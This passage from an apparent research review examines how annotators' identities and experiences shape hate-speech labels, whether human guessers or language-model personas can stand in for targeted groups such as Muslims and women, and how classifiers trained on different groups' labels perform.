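If a person would otherwise have a 30% chance of calling a comment toxic, having been a target raises it to about 39%. But targets have presumably also witnessed toxic content, which lowers the odds. Multiplying the two odds ratios gives 1.16, which would raise the 30% chance to 33%. By this estimate, people who have been harassed are only slightly more likely to call a comment toxic than people who have never encountered online abuse.

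LGBTQ+ identity still has an odds ratio of 1.64 when the model includes harassment, so people's answers to the harassment question don't fully account for the difference. The question may be too crude, since somebody who received one insult gives the same answer as somebody who has had threats for years. Or LGBTQ+ people may learn from friends and the news to recognize hostility without being personally attacked.

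These figures describe general strictness, because the comments covered many subjects. They don't contradict the amplified harm that Suvarna and colleagues found, where outsiders rated posts about LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than LGBTQ+ annotators did.

People for whom religion is very important were stricter even though the comments had no particular connection with their faith. If the Muslim volunteers in the Brexit study were more religious than the control group, part of the gap could come from their religiosity rather than from being the target of the tweets.

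One problem with the harassment result is that Kumar and colleagues asked about harassment after the labeling task. People who had just called many comments toxic may have remembered more incidents or counted milder ones. Still, *PluriHarms* (2026) reports a similar result for people's ratings of how harmful prompts to AI systems were. Experience of online toxicity was among the strongest predictors of a high rating. So was frequent social media use, which is hard to reconcile with Kumar and colleagues' suggestion that seeing a lot of abuse makes people less sensitive to it.

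### What outlasted the demographic factors

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) included many possible explanations in the same models. They reanalyzed four datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive language, using up to 19 facts about each annotator and more than 300 features of the text. Their method shrinks weak or uncertain effects toward zero and keeps only those that remain clearly different from zero. It also gives each annotator a separate baseline, because some annotators are stricter than others.

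In two of the datasets, including the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, no annotator characteristic survived by itself. In a third, with annotators from many countries, only "care", a score for how much a person values protecting vulnerable people from harm, survived in both halves of the sample. In the fourth, Kumar and colleagues' data, two annotator variables survived in all three samples tested: whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment and whether they wanted it removed.

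Those two answers are closer to further versions of the toxicity rating than to causes of it, because the same person gave them about the same comment at about the same time. Including them in the model can also hide real causes. If harassment makes people both find a comment toxic and want it removed, it will explain little of the toxicity rating once the model accounts for who wants the comment removed. The result for care is more informative because that questionnaire doesn't mention any of the comments.

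The lack of significant demographic effects is also weak evidence that groups don't differ. Maurer and colleagues reran the original analysis from *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, which had found several significant differences by race and age. None was significant once the model gave each annotator a separate baseline, but the estimates barely changed. The estimate for Black annotators went from 0.18 to 0.19 points, while its standard error rose from about 0.04 to 0.16. The original model had treated about 50 ratings from one person almost as if they came from 50 people. With only 262 annotators, the data can't show whether the differences are real.

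Most importantly, none of these models has a variable for whether the annotator belongs to the group a post attacks. Sachdeva and colleagues did include one in their analysis of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, and found that Black and white annotators were stricter about attacks on their own race. Maurer and colleagues come closest to such a variable with combinations of annotators and words. In the international dataset, for instance, women seemed to give higher ratings to comments with words for prostitutes.

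### A conversation before labeling

Surveys can show only what correlates with a label. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) instead tested whether annotators would label posts differently after talking about their own lives. Dataset makers usually record an annotator's background on a form and assume that the annotator draws on the relevant knowledge when reading a post. Munir and colleagues doubted this, so they tried to bring that knowledge to mind before annotation.

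They recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada. Half had direct experience of the subject they would label, according to their profiles on the recruitment platform. For immigration, these were people who had moved to their country of residence. For religion, they were members of a minority faith, and for gender, they were women, non-binary people or people who weren't heterosexual. The other half were people born in the country for immigration, Christians or non-religious people for religion, and heterosexual men for gender.

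Of the 104, 60 went through the extra stage before labeling:

1. They read a short story about a local dispute, such as a town meeting on housing for undocumented migrants.
2. A language model asked them up to five questions about their own connection to the subject.
3. The model turned their answers into a short first-person narrative, which they could reread while labeling.

The other 44 did none of this. Everyone then rated ten posts on one subject for harm, from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful), said how relevant each post felt to their identity or experience, and wrote at least 50 words explaining each rating.

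The 30 posts were synthetic. Munir and colleagues kept only those that could pass as ordinary opinion but that someone with direct experience might read differently. One reads, "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." These posts are closer to the disputed Brexit tweets, in which hostility took the form of comment on immigration, than to open abuse.

| | No conversation | Conversation |
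|---|---|---|
| Harm, all posts | 2.78 | 3.12 |
| Harm, immigration posts | about 2.75 | about 3.09 |
| Harm, religion posts | 2.53 | 3.33 |
| Harm, gender posts | 2.94 | 2.88 |
| Relevance to own identity | 2.94 | 3.35 |
| Posts rated "clearly harmful" | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.111 | 0.066 |

The rises in harm ratings (p = .029) and relevance ratings (p = .041) were both significant. The immigration figures follow from the overall averages and those for the other subjects. The average rating for eight posts that mixed subjects, such as religion and gender, rose from 2.91 to 3.27.

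Annotators agreed very little before the conversation, as expected for posts chosen to divide people, and even less afterward. On the gender posts, the average rating stayed about the same but the ratings spread out, so some annotators found the posts more harmful after the conversation and others found them less harmful.

### Recruiting for experience made no significant difference

People recruited for lived experience found the posts more relevant to themselves than the other participants did, but the two groups' harm ratings did not differ significantly (p = .61).

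| Average harm rating | No conversation | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited for lived experience | 2.88 | 3.16 |
| Not recruited for it | 2.68 | 3.08 |

Munir and colleagues conclude that an annotator's position is more like a state that the task can activate than a fixed attribute. As further evidence, they analyzed 240 written explanations from 24 participants. Among people not recruited for lived experience, 10% of explanations written without the conversation mentioned some aspect of the writer's own background, compared with 48% of those written with it, though each figure comes from only six people. The aspect mentioned was often different from the one used for recruitment. For example, some of the heterosexual men labeling gender posts wrote about class or the region they grew up in.

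However, p = .61 doesn't show that recruitment has no effect. Across both conditions, people recruited for lived experience rated posts about 0.13 points higher. Judging by the reported effect sizes, the margin of error is roughly 0.3 points, so the true difference could be as large as the conversation's effect. The recruitment groups also overlapped. In the religion group, five of the 12 people who were supposed to lack direct experience said they had it.

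The results by subject are even less certain. The rise from 2.53 to 3.33 on religion posts comes from comparing 12 people with 12 others, and only six of the 24 were Muslim. The immigration results come from 56 participants, but Munir and colleagues were still adjusting the conversation while those people took part.

### Did participants give the answers they thought were wanted?

Participants had just spent ten minutes describing their experience of prejudice to a researcher's chatbot, so they could reasonably have guessed that the researcher expected them to find prejudice. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but their main counterargument is that pressure toward one answer should make people agree, and the ratings instead became more varied.

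This argument works only if everyone responds to the pressure. Suppose 12 people would all rate a post 2. If six of them respond to it and answer 4 instead, the average rises to 3 and agreement falls. One would therefore expect disagreement to rise if only some participants tried to please.

Ratings of the religion posts rose without spreading out much, so Munir and colleagues' argument doesn't cover the posts where the effect was largest. The story shown before these posts may partly explain the rise. It described a bakery that faced hostile reviews and a boycott after celebrating a minority religious holiday. The researchers meant their stories to be neutral, but this one shows a religious minority under attack. The story for the gender posts included complaints from both sides, and the average rating of those posts didn't rise. Reading the stories could have produced this pattern even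 if nobody had talked about their own life.

The language model is another possible influence. In five of the 12 cases the researchers checked, the narrative included something the conversation didn't support, so some annotators were rereading a partly invented account of themselves. Two of the 12 participants ended all ten of their explanations with the same sentence, which looks more like compliance than reflection.

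A comparison group that read the same story and then chatted about something unrelated would help separate these influences. The experiment shows that what annotators do before labeling can change their ratings by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, but it's less clear that their own experience made the difference. The effect would probably be smaller for real posts, since Munir and colleagues chose theirs to be especially sensitive to background.

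### Disagreement inside communities over reclaimed slurs

If members of a targeted group disagree among themselves, neither recruitment nor conversation would produce a single group view. The 21 annotators in Chance and colleagues' study of reclaimed slurs often disagreed with one another. The researchers recruited them through three networks of AI researchers, Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, and deliberately gave them no training. Six people labeled posts with the slur against Black people, six labeled posts with the slur against gay people, and nine labeled posts with the slur against women.

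The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for four of the questions.

| Question | Slur against Black people | Slur against gay people | Slur against women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| What kind of reclaimed use is it, if any? | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Report it, if the author is a member? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it, if the author is an outsider? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

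Most of the figures for reporting are close to the 0.20 that Röttger and colleagues found when they asked a general group of annotators for their personal views on hateful posts. Sharing an identity with the target did not make these annotators agree much more. They also disagreed when the question told them whether to imagine the author as a member of the group.

The −0.06 probably doesn't reflect systematic disagreement, which is how Chance and colleagues interpret negative values. Alpha can also be negative when annotators nearly all agree. For example, if five of six annotators favor reporting each post and one doesn't, alpha is about −0.2. The study's annotators gave answers about outsiders using this slur that were close to the scores of Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector, and those scores were never low. This suggests that the annotators wanted most of these posts reported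 and differed over a few.

Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest reasons for some of the disagreement. One trans person did not reclaim the slur against gay people and thought of it as belonging to gay men. The study counted this person as a member of the targeted group, but they considered themselves an outsider when it came to this word. Others had grown up outside the United States with different slurs, or had changed their minds about a word after moving into a new community. People also sometimes missed references. For example, two readers disagreed about a tweet on wanting "a lemonade moment" because only one connected it with Beyoncé.

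Chance and colleagues don't claim that 21 people from AI networks represent their communities. The annotators' disagreement is more striking because they had similar professional backgrounds, but some were not native English speakers, which could have added to the disagreement. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether members disagree with each other as much as they disagree with outsiders.

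It also concerns posts that are unusually hard to label. The three Muslim annotators in the Brexit study reached a kappa of 0.58 on hate speech, but they had training and were labeling tweets about immigrants and Muslims, not friendly uses of slurs. Members of a targeted group can disagree about language used within the group even when they agree fairly well about hostility from outsiders.

### Trait, proxy or state

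The argument for treating membership as a fixed trait is that some differences between groups remain after researchers account for other factors. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, for example, LGBTQ+ people were still stricter. These remaining differences are a reason to keep recording membership, because no available question about harassment replaces it. But if membership affected every member in the same way, members would agree much more than Chance and colleagues found, and membership would predict individual labels better than it does.

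Group membership seems to be a proxy for several things. When annotators label racism against Black people, their beliefs are much more closely associated with their labels than their race is, even allowing for the overlap between the questionnaire and the posts. Annotators' own experience of harassment has a smaller and less certain effect. Neither result comes from a study of Muslims or immigrants, for whom religiousness, migration and experience of hostility may each matter.

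The idea of a state that the task can activate has the least evidence, but it is compatible with the other two. A Muslim annotator may have relevant experience and think of it while reading one tweet but not the next. Munir and colleagues found something like this in the written explanations, where the same people drew on their own background for some posts and relied on the wording for others.

An experiment with Muslim and non-Muslim annotators could separate these accounts. Each group would label the same real tweets, half of them after a conversation about their own experience and half after an equally long one about something else. If membership is a fixed trait, the gap between the groups' labels should be the same in both conditions. If it depends on an annotator's state at the time, the conversation should change the gap. If it is a proxy for having faced hostility, the gap should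 be smaller between Muslims and non-Muslims who have faced about the same amount.

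## Can other people or language models stand in for the targeted group?

An experiment like that needs many Muslim annotators, but even large datasets have few, so researchers have tried substitutes. Some ask people outside a group to predict how its members would label a post. Others ask a language model to make the same prediction, or tell it to answer as if it belonged to the group.

### Guessing what share of women would call a comment toxic

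*Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested human predictions with women and men. Both groups are easy to recruit, so the researchers could check the predictions against many real labels. They used 120 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, half aimed at women and half at men.

In a pilot, 546 American crowdworkers rated how toxic they found comments, until each comment had at least 50 labels from women and 50 from men. The researchers defined a comment's female toxicity rate as the share of women who called it toxic or very toxic, and calculated a male rate the same way. Another 258 people then estimated these rates, some for only one sex per comment and others for both. In most studies of vicarious judgement, participants instead give a single label on behalf of a whole group, as if its members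 all agreed.

The researchers scored the estimates by mean squared error, the average squared distance from the real rate, which has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Collecting more answers reduces variance, or scatter, but not bias. Women's own labels give an unbiased estimate of the female rate, but an estimate from only a few labels has high variance because each label is just a yes or a no. The guesses varied less but had a large bias toward the middle, being too low for toxic comments and too high for harmless ones.

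In an invented example, 80% of women find a comment toxic. As an estimate of that share, one woman's label, counted as 1 for toxic or 0 for not toxic, has an expected squared error of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Men's guesses of the share average 50%, with a standard deviation of 30 points, so one guess has an expected squared error of 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Averaging more men's guesses reduces only the second term, which comes from the spread of the guesses, because their average would still be 30 points too low.

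| What the budget buys | Error of women's labels | Error of men's guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 label or 1 guess | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 10 labels or 10 guesses | 0.016 | 0.099 |
| 1 label or 10 guesses | 0.16 | 0.099 |
| 2 labels or 20 guesses | 0.08 | 0.095 |

The real results had the same pattern. When labels and guesses cost the same, asking the group directly was better at every budget. When a label from the target group cost ten times as much as an outsider's guess, guesses were better if the budget would buy only one such label. People who estimated both sexes' rates were less biased, so their guesses could be as useful as the group's own labels at somewhat larger budgets.

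The tenfold price is an assumption. Participants actually received $1.20 for labeling 24 comments and $1.60 for estimating rates, so the estimates cost more than the labels. A high price is more realistic for labels from Muslim immigrants, but outsiders may also know less about them than men know about women.

With a small budget, the best estimates combined many cheap guesses with one to three direct labels. The method estimates each guesser's bias, subtracts it, and then moves the result toward the direct labels. Suppose the corrected guesses average 50% and two women both say "toxic". If the women's labels have a weight of 0.3, the estimate becomes 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%. Duan and colleagues say they don't advocate replacing direct labels with guesses.

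### Language models as predictors

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, makes the strongest case for substitutes. The team asked language models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, to estimate the same percentages for the same 120 comments. A single model estimate of the female rate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. This accuracy is useful because many hate speech datasets have only about three labels per post.

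It is still not very precise. In the invented example, four women's labels have an expected squared error of 0.04, or a typical error of 20 percentage points. Asking ten more women would reduce the error a lot, but asking the same model again would help little because it gives nearly the same answer.

A model could also do well by predicting how people in general react, without knowing how women and men differ. Amin and colleagues therefore tested how well the estimates tracked the difference between two groups on each comment. Human guessers tracked the difference between men and non-binary people better than most of the models did. This is a serious weakness in the models for anyone studying the gap between target-group and control-group annotators, but the result is uncertain because each comment had only about 15 labels from non-binary people.

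On a separate set of chatbot conversations, GPT-OSS made larger errors when estimating the reactions of Black people than those of white people. Its errors grew as the group became more specific, for example from college-educated people to college-educated Black women. Turning on a model's reasoning mode sometimes made its estimates worse. The reasoning tended to shift to whether the comment met the definition of toxicity, rather than how people would react to it.

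### Three tests of simulated identities

A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a particular kind of person. *From Self to Other* (Piot and Parapar, 2026) tested such prompts on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, excluding "unsure" labels. The study used three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Nemo 12B and Qwen 3 14B) and five pairs of identities. The basic prompt named the identity and asked for a true-or-false answer on whether a comment was hate speech.

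They first tested whether simulated groups disagree as much as real ones. For the human baseline, they took each group's majority label on comments with at least two annotators from each group. The table shows Cohen's kappa for each pair of groups.

| Identity pair | Comments | Real people | Llama 3.1 | Nemo | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 1,697 | 0.649 | 0.258 | 0.678 | 0.135 |
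| White and Black | 213 | 0.760 | 0.512 | 0.707 | 0.262 |
| Christian and atheist | 304 | 0.645 | 0.000 | 0.673 | 0.301 |
| Liberal and conservative | 96 | 0.812 | 0.209 | 0.328 | 0.395 |
| Straight and gay | 102 | 0.863 | 0.550 | 0.884 | 0.292 |

Nemo comes close to the human figures on every pair except politics. For example, its simulated men and women agreed with each other about as often as real men and women did. But other results in the study show that its personas' labels matched those of real annotators no better than chance, with kappas slightly below zero.

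The second test was meant to show whether annotators respond differently when a comment targets their own group. Piot and Parapar call the score "in-group sensitivity":

in-group sensitivity = kappa with outsiders on comments about the group − kappa with outsiders on other comments

The name is misleading because the score measures a change in agreement, not severity. If a strict annotator and a lenient one swapped all their labels, kappa between them would stay the same, so the score can't show which side labels more posts hateful. A group that became much stricter than everyone else when posts attacked it would probably get a negative score, although Piot and Parapar treat a positive score as the sign of greater sensitivity.

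The human scores were +0.195 for Black annotators, −0.205 for white annotators, −0.156 for women and −0.148 for men. Llama's persona scores for the same groups were +0.080, +0.086, +0.001 and −0.062, respectively. The other two models' scores were mostly close to zero. Some human scores are based on very few comments, such as the −0.733 for straight annotators, which is based on 16.

In the third test, models given a persona predicted another group's labels. Llama's kappa with men's real labels was 0.033 when it answered as a woman, and rose to 0.425 when it predicted, as a woman, what men would say. However, its agreement with annotators of all kinds rose almost as much, from 0.035 to 0.391. The improvement seems to come more from undoing the damage the persona had done to the labels than from capturing anything particular to men. Nemo and Qwen 3 gained little.

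Even Llama's predictions agreed with the real groups at only 0.39 to 0.51. In all five pairs, the real groups agreed with each other more than that, although on partly different comments. By this rough comparison, men's labels would be a better substitute for women's labels than Llama's predictions of them.

No model passed all three tests. Nemo came closest on the first and Llama on the other two, while Qwen 3 did poorly throughout.

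### Why high agreement can be a bad sign

When Llama's simulated men and women each predicted the other's labels, the kappa between them was 0.861, well above the human kappa of 0.649. A larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.898 with the ordinary persona prompt. A model that ignored the identity and gave both personas the same labels would score a perfect 1, so high agreement can mean that the model fails to reproduce the differences a researcher wants to record.

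The wording of the prompt had a similar effect. Piot and Parapar tried three descriptions of the same identities on the smaller Llama model:

| Description in the prompt | Kappa between simulated men and women |
|---|---|
| Names the identity | 0.258 |
| Adds that it shapes the person's values and sensitivity to language | 0.579 |
| Adds a life history of encountering abuse | 0.937 |

A researcher could therefore conclude that men and women disagree greatly or hardly at all, depending on a few sentences in the prompt. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) also reports that adding more demographic attributes can reduce agreement between models and people.

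A kappa above the human level of 0.649 doesn't prove that a model has erased real differences between the two groups. A human group's majority label may come from only two people, so the human kappa reflects mistakes and individual strictness as well as group differences. Labels that perfectly simulated each group's typical views might therefore agree somewhat more than the human labels do.

The better check is whether simulated groups disagree about the same comments as real groups. All three models together rarely reproduced a real split between men and women. For example, women called a comment comparing a woman to a whale hateful and men did not, but each model gave its male and female personas the same label. Real men and women agreed about a remark on lynching a Black man, but all three models gave their male and female personas different labels.

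### Accuracy against whose labels?

Some persona studies never compare the simulated group with the real one. Das, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection*, prompted four older models to label posts as a Muslim and then as a non-Muslim. The labels differed on about 3% to 11% of posts. Das and colleagues discuss these differences as if they showed how personal identity shapes annotation, but they had no Muslim annotators to compare the models with.

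Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini on 1,200 ToxiGen statements about six groups. They compared personas from the targeted group with personas from outside it, such as a Muslim with a Catholic. With short prompts, Gemini was more accurate with the target-group persona for all six groups, although often only slightly. For example, the F1 score was 0.648 with the Muslim persona and 0.635 with the Catholic one.

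But the same model with no persona scored 0.715 on those statements, beating both personas for every group. Gajewska and colleagues then gave the personas detailed biographies based on Wikipedia searches. Most scores improved, but the outsider persona was now the more accurate of the two in four of 12 comparisons. More importantly, accuracy here means agreement with ToxiGen's crowdworkers, who were not chosen for belonging to the targeted group. If real Muslims disagree with those crowdworkers, a faithful simulation of Muslims would score lower.

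*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared simulated groups with real ones, testing 23 open-weight models on tasks that included rating offensiveness on a five-point scale. Real Black annotators rated Reddit comments 0.21 points above the overall average. Models trained to follow instructions gave ratings 0.32 points higher when told to answer as a Black person, about 50% more than the real difference. Real women's ratings were only 0.01 points above average, but telling these models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.16 points. The models' ratings apparently reflect a stereotype that women and Black people are easily offended.

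The Black persona also made the models' ratings less like those of real Black annotators. Average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.074. The rise in ratings is equivalent to 0.080 on that scale, so almost all of it moved the models further from Black annotators' ratings. Evidently, these models already rated comments as at least as offensive as Black annotators did when the prompt didn't mention race.

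*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) offers some counterevidence on models without personas. Three models agreed with different demographic groups at nearly the same rates, and no group had consistently higher agreement across four datasets. On the offensiveness data that both studies used, however, these models also agreed slightly more with white annotators. A target-group effect should appear in posts about an annotator's own group, but neither study separates these from other posts.

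### Models on the human severity scale

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied the Rasch model to language models' ratings instead of simulating groups. They gave nine main models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ten questions that human annotators had answered for the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. They then placed each model on the human scale of reluctance, where a lower number means a rater is more ready to rate text as hateful.

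All nine models were more likely than the median human to rate text as hateful. GPT-5.4 was closest to the human median at −0.18, and Llama 3.3 70B was furthest at −1.27, with lower scores indicating a greater tendency to give hateful ratings. The 1.09 difference means Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring ratings were about three times GPT-5.4's. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be less likely to rate text as hateful.

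This seems to conflict with the persona study by Gajewska and colleagues, in which Gemini without a persona missed between a third and three-fifths of the statements that crowdworkers considered toxic. But the studies used different models and posts, and Gajewska and colleagues scored answers about hate speech against labels for toxicity, which is a broader category. Sachdeva and Boudol's approach has the advantage of separating a model's general strictness from its response to particular groups, while an F1 score mixes the two.

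All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their general strictness would predict. Most rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted. The higher ratings for comments about Muslims could mean that the models are closer to Muslims' own views, or that any mention of Muslims raises their ratings too much. The human scale can't show which explanation is right, because so few of the annotators whose ratings produced it were Muslim.

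The models were also less likely than people to choose some of the most severe descriptions. One comment swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. About 65% of human annotators agreed that it was dehumanizing, compared with 22% of the models. The order of the questions also affected some models' ratings. When the question about genocide came first, GPT-OSS's odds of choosing a more hateful rating fell by almost half.

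### Cost, exposure and checking

| Study | Models tested | Task | Checked against real members' labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 | Label as a persona | No |
| Gajewska and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini | Label as a persona | No |
| Brown and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Label with no persona | Yes, but not by targeted group |
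| Piot and Parapar | Llama 3.1, Nemo, Qwen 3 | Label as a persona, predict another group | Yes |
| Occhipinti and colleagues | 23 open-weight models, 4 to 70 billion parameters | Label as a persona | Yes, but not by targeted group |
| Amin and colleagues | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-OSS and other open-weight models | Predict a group's toxicity rate | Yes |
| Sachdeva and Boudol | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 30 others | Label with no persona | No |

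The persona studies used small, open-weight or older models, so they are weak evidence of how well the best current models can simulate a group. The newer models in the last two rows did other tasks, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Better models might simulate group differences more accurately, but in Piot and Parapar's study the larger Llama model was less responsive to identity than the smaller one, and no more accurate about it.

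The lower cost of models is a good reason to use them when the alternative is one or two labels per post, or no labels from the targeted group. Brown and colleagues also mention that models can spare people from reading abuse. People who guess the targeted group's labels still have to read the posts.

The argument against using substitutes is that their errors are systematic. If three real annotators happen to be unusually strict, another three may not be. A model that exaggerates how easily Black people take offense will do so on thousands of posts, and its consistency can make the labels look reliable. Using one persona per group also hides disagreement among the group's members. Chance and colleagues criticize even comparisons between real insiders and outsiders for hiding this disagreement.

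Detecting these errors requires labels from real members of the group. This is a particular problem for Muslims and immigrants, because none of these studies compares simulated members of either group with real ones. ModelCitizens would allow a first test for Muslims, because Muslims and non-Muslims labeled the same posts for it. A useful model would have to predict which posts divide the two groups, not just which ones most people find toxic.

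If a model passed such a test, researchers could use it to extend a small set of labels from group members, much as Duan and colleagues used a few direct labels to correct many guesses. Group members would still have to read some abuse, but perhaps hundreds of posts instead of tens of thousands.

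## What classifiers learn from each group's labels

A classifier learns the threshold for hate speech used in its training labels, and merged labels drop the judgments of outvoted annotators. Leonardelli and colleagues give an example from the Brexit data, a tweet that describes "an invasion of soldiers not a migration of refugees". Two of the six annotators called it hateful, so its merged label is "not hateful". A classifier trained on the merged labels learns to label such language about refugees the same way.

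### Four classifiers for the Brexit tweets

Akhtar and colleagues tested how much the choice of labels matters, using tweets that Muslim immigrants and a control group had both labeled. They set aside 15% of the tweets for testing and made three versions of the rest. One version had the control group's majority labels, another had the immigrants' majority labels, and the third had the merged labels of all six annotators. They trained a copy of BERT, a language model from Google, on each version. A fourth system, "Inclusive", flags a tweet if either of the two classifiers trained on one group's labels does.

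The first three columns of the table give the published scores for hate speech. The last two give tweet counts that can be worked out from those scores. All four sets of scores are consistent with a test set of 168 tweets, of which 18 were hateful.

| Training labels | Accuracy | Recall | F1 | Hateful tweets caught, of 18 | Other tweets flagged, of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 0.881 | 0.518 | 0.514 | 1 | 3 |
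| Merged | 0.845 | 0.742 | 0.684 | 11 | 19 |
| Target group | 0.845 | 0.889 | 0.736 | 17 | 25 |
| Either group | 0.839 | 0.886 | 0.730 | 17 | 26 |

Recall here is the average of the share of hateful tweets that a classifier flags (the usual meaning of recall) and the share of other tweets that it does not flag. A classifier that never flags anything would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second, for a recall of 0.5. The control-trained classifier scored 0.518, so it is close to useless. It still has the highest accuracy of the four because 150 of the 168 tweets were not hateful, though flagging nothing would have given an even higher accuracy of 0.893.

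The two group-trained classifiers disagreed on 40 tweets, 39 of which only the target-trained classifier flagged. The either-group rule therefore flagged just one tweet that the target-trained classifier had not, and that tweet was not hateful.

The one-sided disagreement among the annotators clearly carried over to the classifiers, but part of the reason may be that some training sets had far fewer hateful examples. Judging by how often each group said "hateful", the training tweets included about 190 hateful examples with the target group's labels, 90 with the merged labels and 40 with the control group's. A classifier that sees only 40 examples of a rare class may learn to ignore it, whatever the examples are. Removing hateful examples from the target group's training set until 40 were left would show how much of the gap is due to the number of examples alone.

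The target-trained classifier also had a higher F1 than the merged one for aggressiveness (0.733 against 0.686), offensiveness (0.821 against 0.720) and stereotype (0.640 against 0.541). On stereotype, the control-trained classifier was more accurate than the target-trained one, but its F1 was only 0.514. It was more accurate because it flagged just two tweets, one of them correctly, while the target-trained classifier identified 12 of 20 stereotypes and wrongly flagged 27 other tweets. Akhtar and colleagues write that the control-trained classifier did better on stereotype, perhaps because people with linguistic training recognize implicit stereotypes more easily, but it missed 19 of the 20 stereotypes.

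### Whose labels the classifiers were scored against

Whether a tweet counts as "caught" or "wrongly flagged" depends on who labeled the test tweets, which Akhtar and colleagues never state directly. In an earlier paper on the same method, they scored every classifier against a single test set. In the Brexit paper, they call it "unfair" to evaluate group-trained models on merged labels, which suggests that they had done so.

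The number of hateful tweets in the test set also supports this. The merged labels mark 9.5% of all the tweets as hateful, which would give about 16 in a test set of 168. The target group's labels would give about 33 and the control group's about 7. The test set had 18, so it almost certainly used the merged labels.

That makes the target-trained classifier's result more impressive in one way, since it reproduced the merged labels better than the classifier trained on them. It also means that the Muslim annotators may have considered some of its 25 false alarms hateful. Their labels probably mark about 15 more test tweets as hateful than the merged labels do, and the classifier may have flagged many of these.

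The control-trained classifier would have won instead, at least on accuracy, if the test had used the control group's labels. Only about seven test tweets would then have counted as hateful, so at least 35 of the target-trained classifier's 42 flags would have been false alarms. The control-trained classifier flagged only four tweets, so it would have made at most about 11 errors, counting both false alarms and missed hateful tweets.

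The test is also small. If the target-trained classifier caught all 11 of the hateful tweets that the merged one did, plus six more, chance alone would produce a gap that lopsided about 3% of the time. If the merged classifier caught the one hateful tweet that the target-trained one missed, that probability rises to about 7%. The scores also appear to come from a single training run, and a second run could have classified several tweets differently. In the earlier paper, Akhtar and colleagues averaged five runs, and the precision of one classifier on one dataset had a standard deviation of about 0.18 across runs.

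Each classifier should be scored against each group's labels separately, which is a fairer test. Anyone can now do this, because *BREXIT* lists every annotator's label and group.

### Predicting the targeted group's ratings

Few datasets have labels from three members of the targeted group for every post. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) tried to estimate the group's view from ordinary data, in which its members are a small part of the annotator pool. They used the survey by Kumar and colleagues, where each comment has ratings from five Americans who also answered questions about themselves.

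Their system works in three steps:

1. A version of the language model GPT-2 reads the post and writes down which group or groups it targets. Fleisig and colleagues had trained it on a separate dataset that names the target of each post.
2. A second language model, RoBERTa, predicts how offensive a particular person would find the post, from 0 to 4. It reads the post together with a description of the person, such as their age, race, politics and religion, whether they have been a target of toxic comments, and whether they think such comments are a problem.
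3. The system picks out the annotators who belong to the predicted target group and averages their predicted ratings. It also calculates how much those ratings vary, as a sign of disagreement inside the group.

Suppose a post says that a new mosque will ruin a town, and two of the five annotators are Muslim. The first model should write "Muslims". If the second model predicts ratings of 3 and 4 for the Muslim annotators and 1 for each of the other three, the estimate for the group is 3.5, while the average for all five is 2. The system can then mark the post as one where the majority may be wrong.

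The baseline was a model that read only the text. The table shows the average error for members of the targeted group.

| What the system predicted | Text only | With descriptions of annotators | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member's rating | 0.89 | 0.73 | 18% |
| Average rating of members | 0.76 | 0.59 | 22% |
| Variance among members | 1.69 | 1.22 | 28% |
| Average rating, when members found the post offensive | 0.96 | 0.80 | 17% |

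These were good results for 2023, but an error of 0.59 on a five-point scale is large enough to hide many real disagreements. Fleisig and colleagues report how close the predicted ratings were, but not how often the system correctly identified posts on which the targeted group and the majority disagreed.

The first step is a weak point. When Fleisig and colleagues checked 100 posts by hand, the system had named exactly the right groups for 58% of them and at least partly the right groups for 81%. It most often missed targets defined by race or religion. These mistakes don't lower its scores in the table, because the researchers compared its predictions with the real ratings of whichever group it had named. If it mistook a post about Muslims for one about women, they scored it on how well it predicted women's ratings.

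The descriptions may also have worked partly by identifying individuals. Over 91% of the distinct combinations of answers were unique to one annotator, and each person had rated about 20 comments, most of them in the training data. Orlikowski and colleagues later found that demographic details helped mainly by identifying individuals and did little for new annotators. But adding annotator identification numbers made Fleisig and colleagues' model worse. They suspect that a language model gets little from a number that has no meaning as text.

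### Moderation tools and the targeted groups' labels

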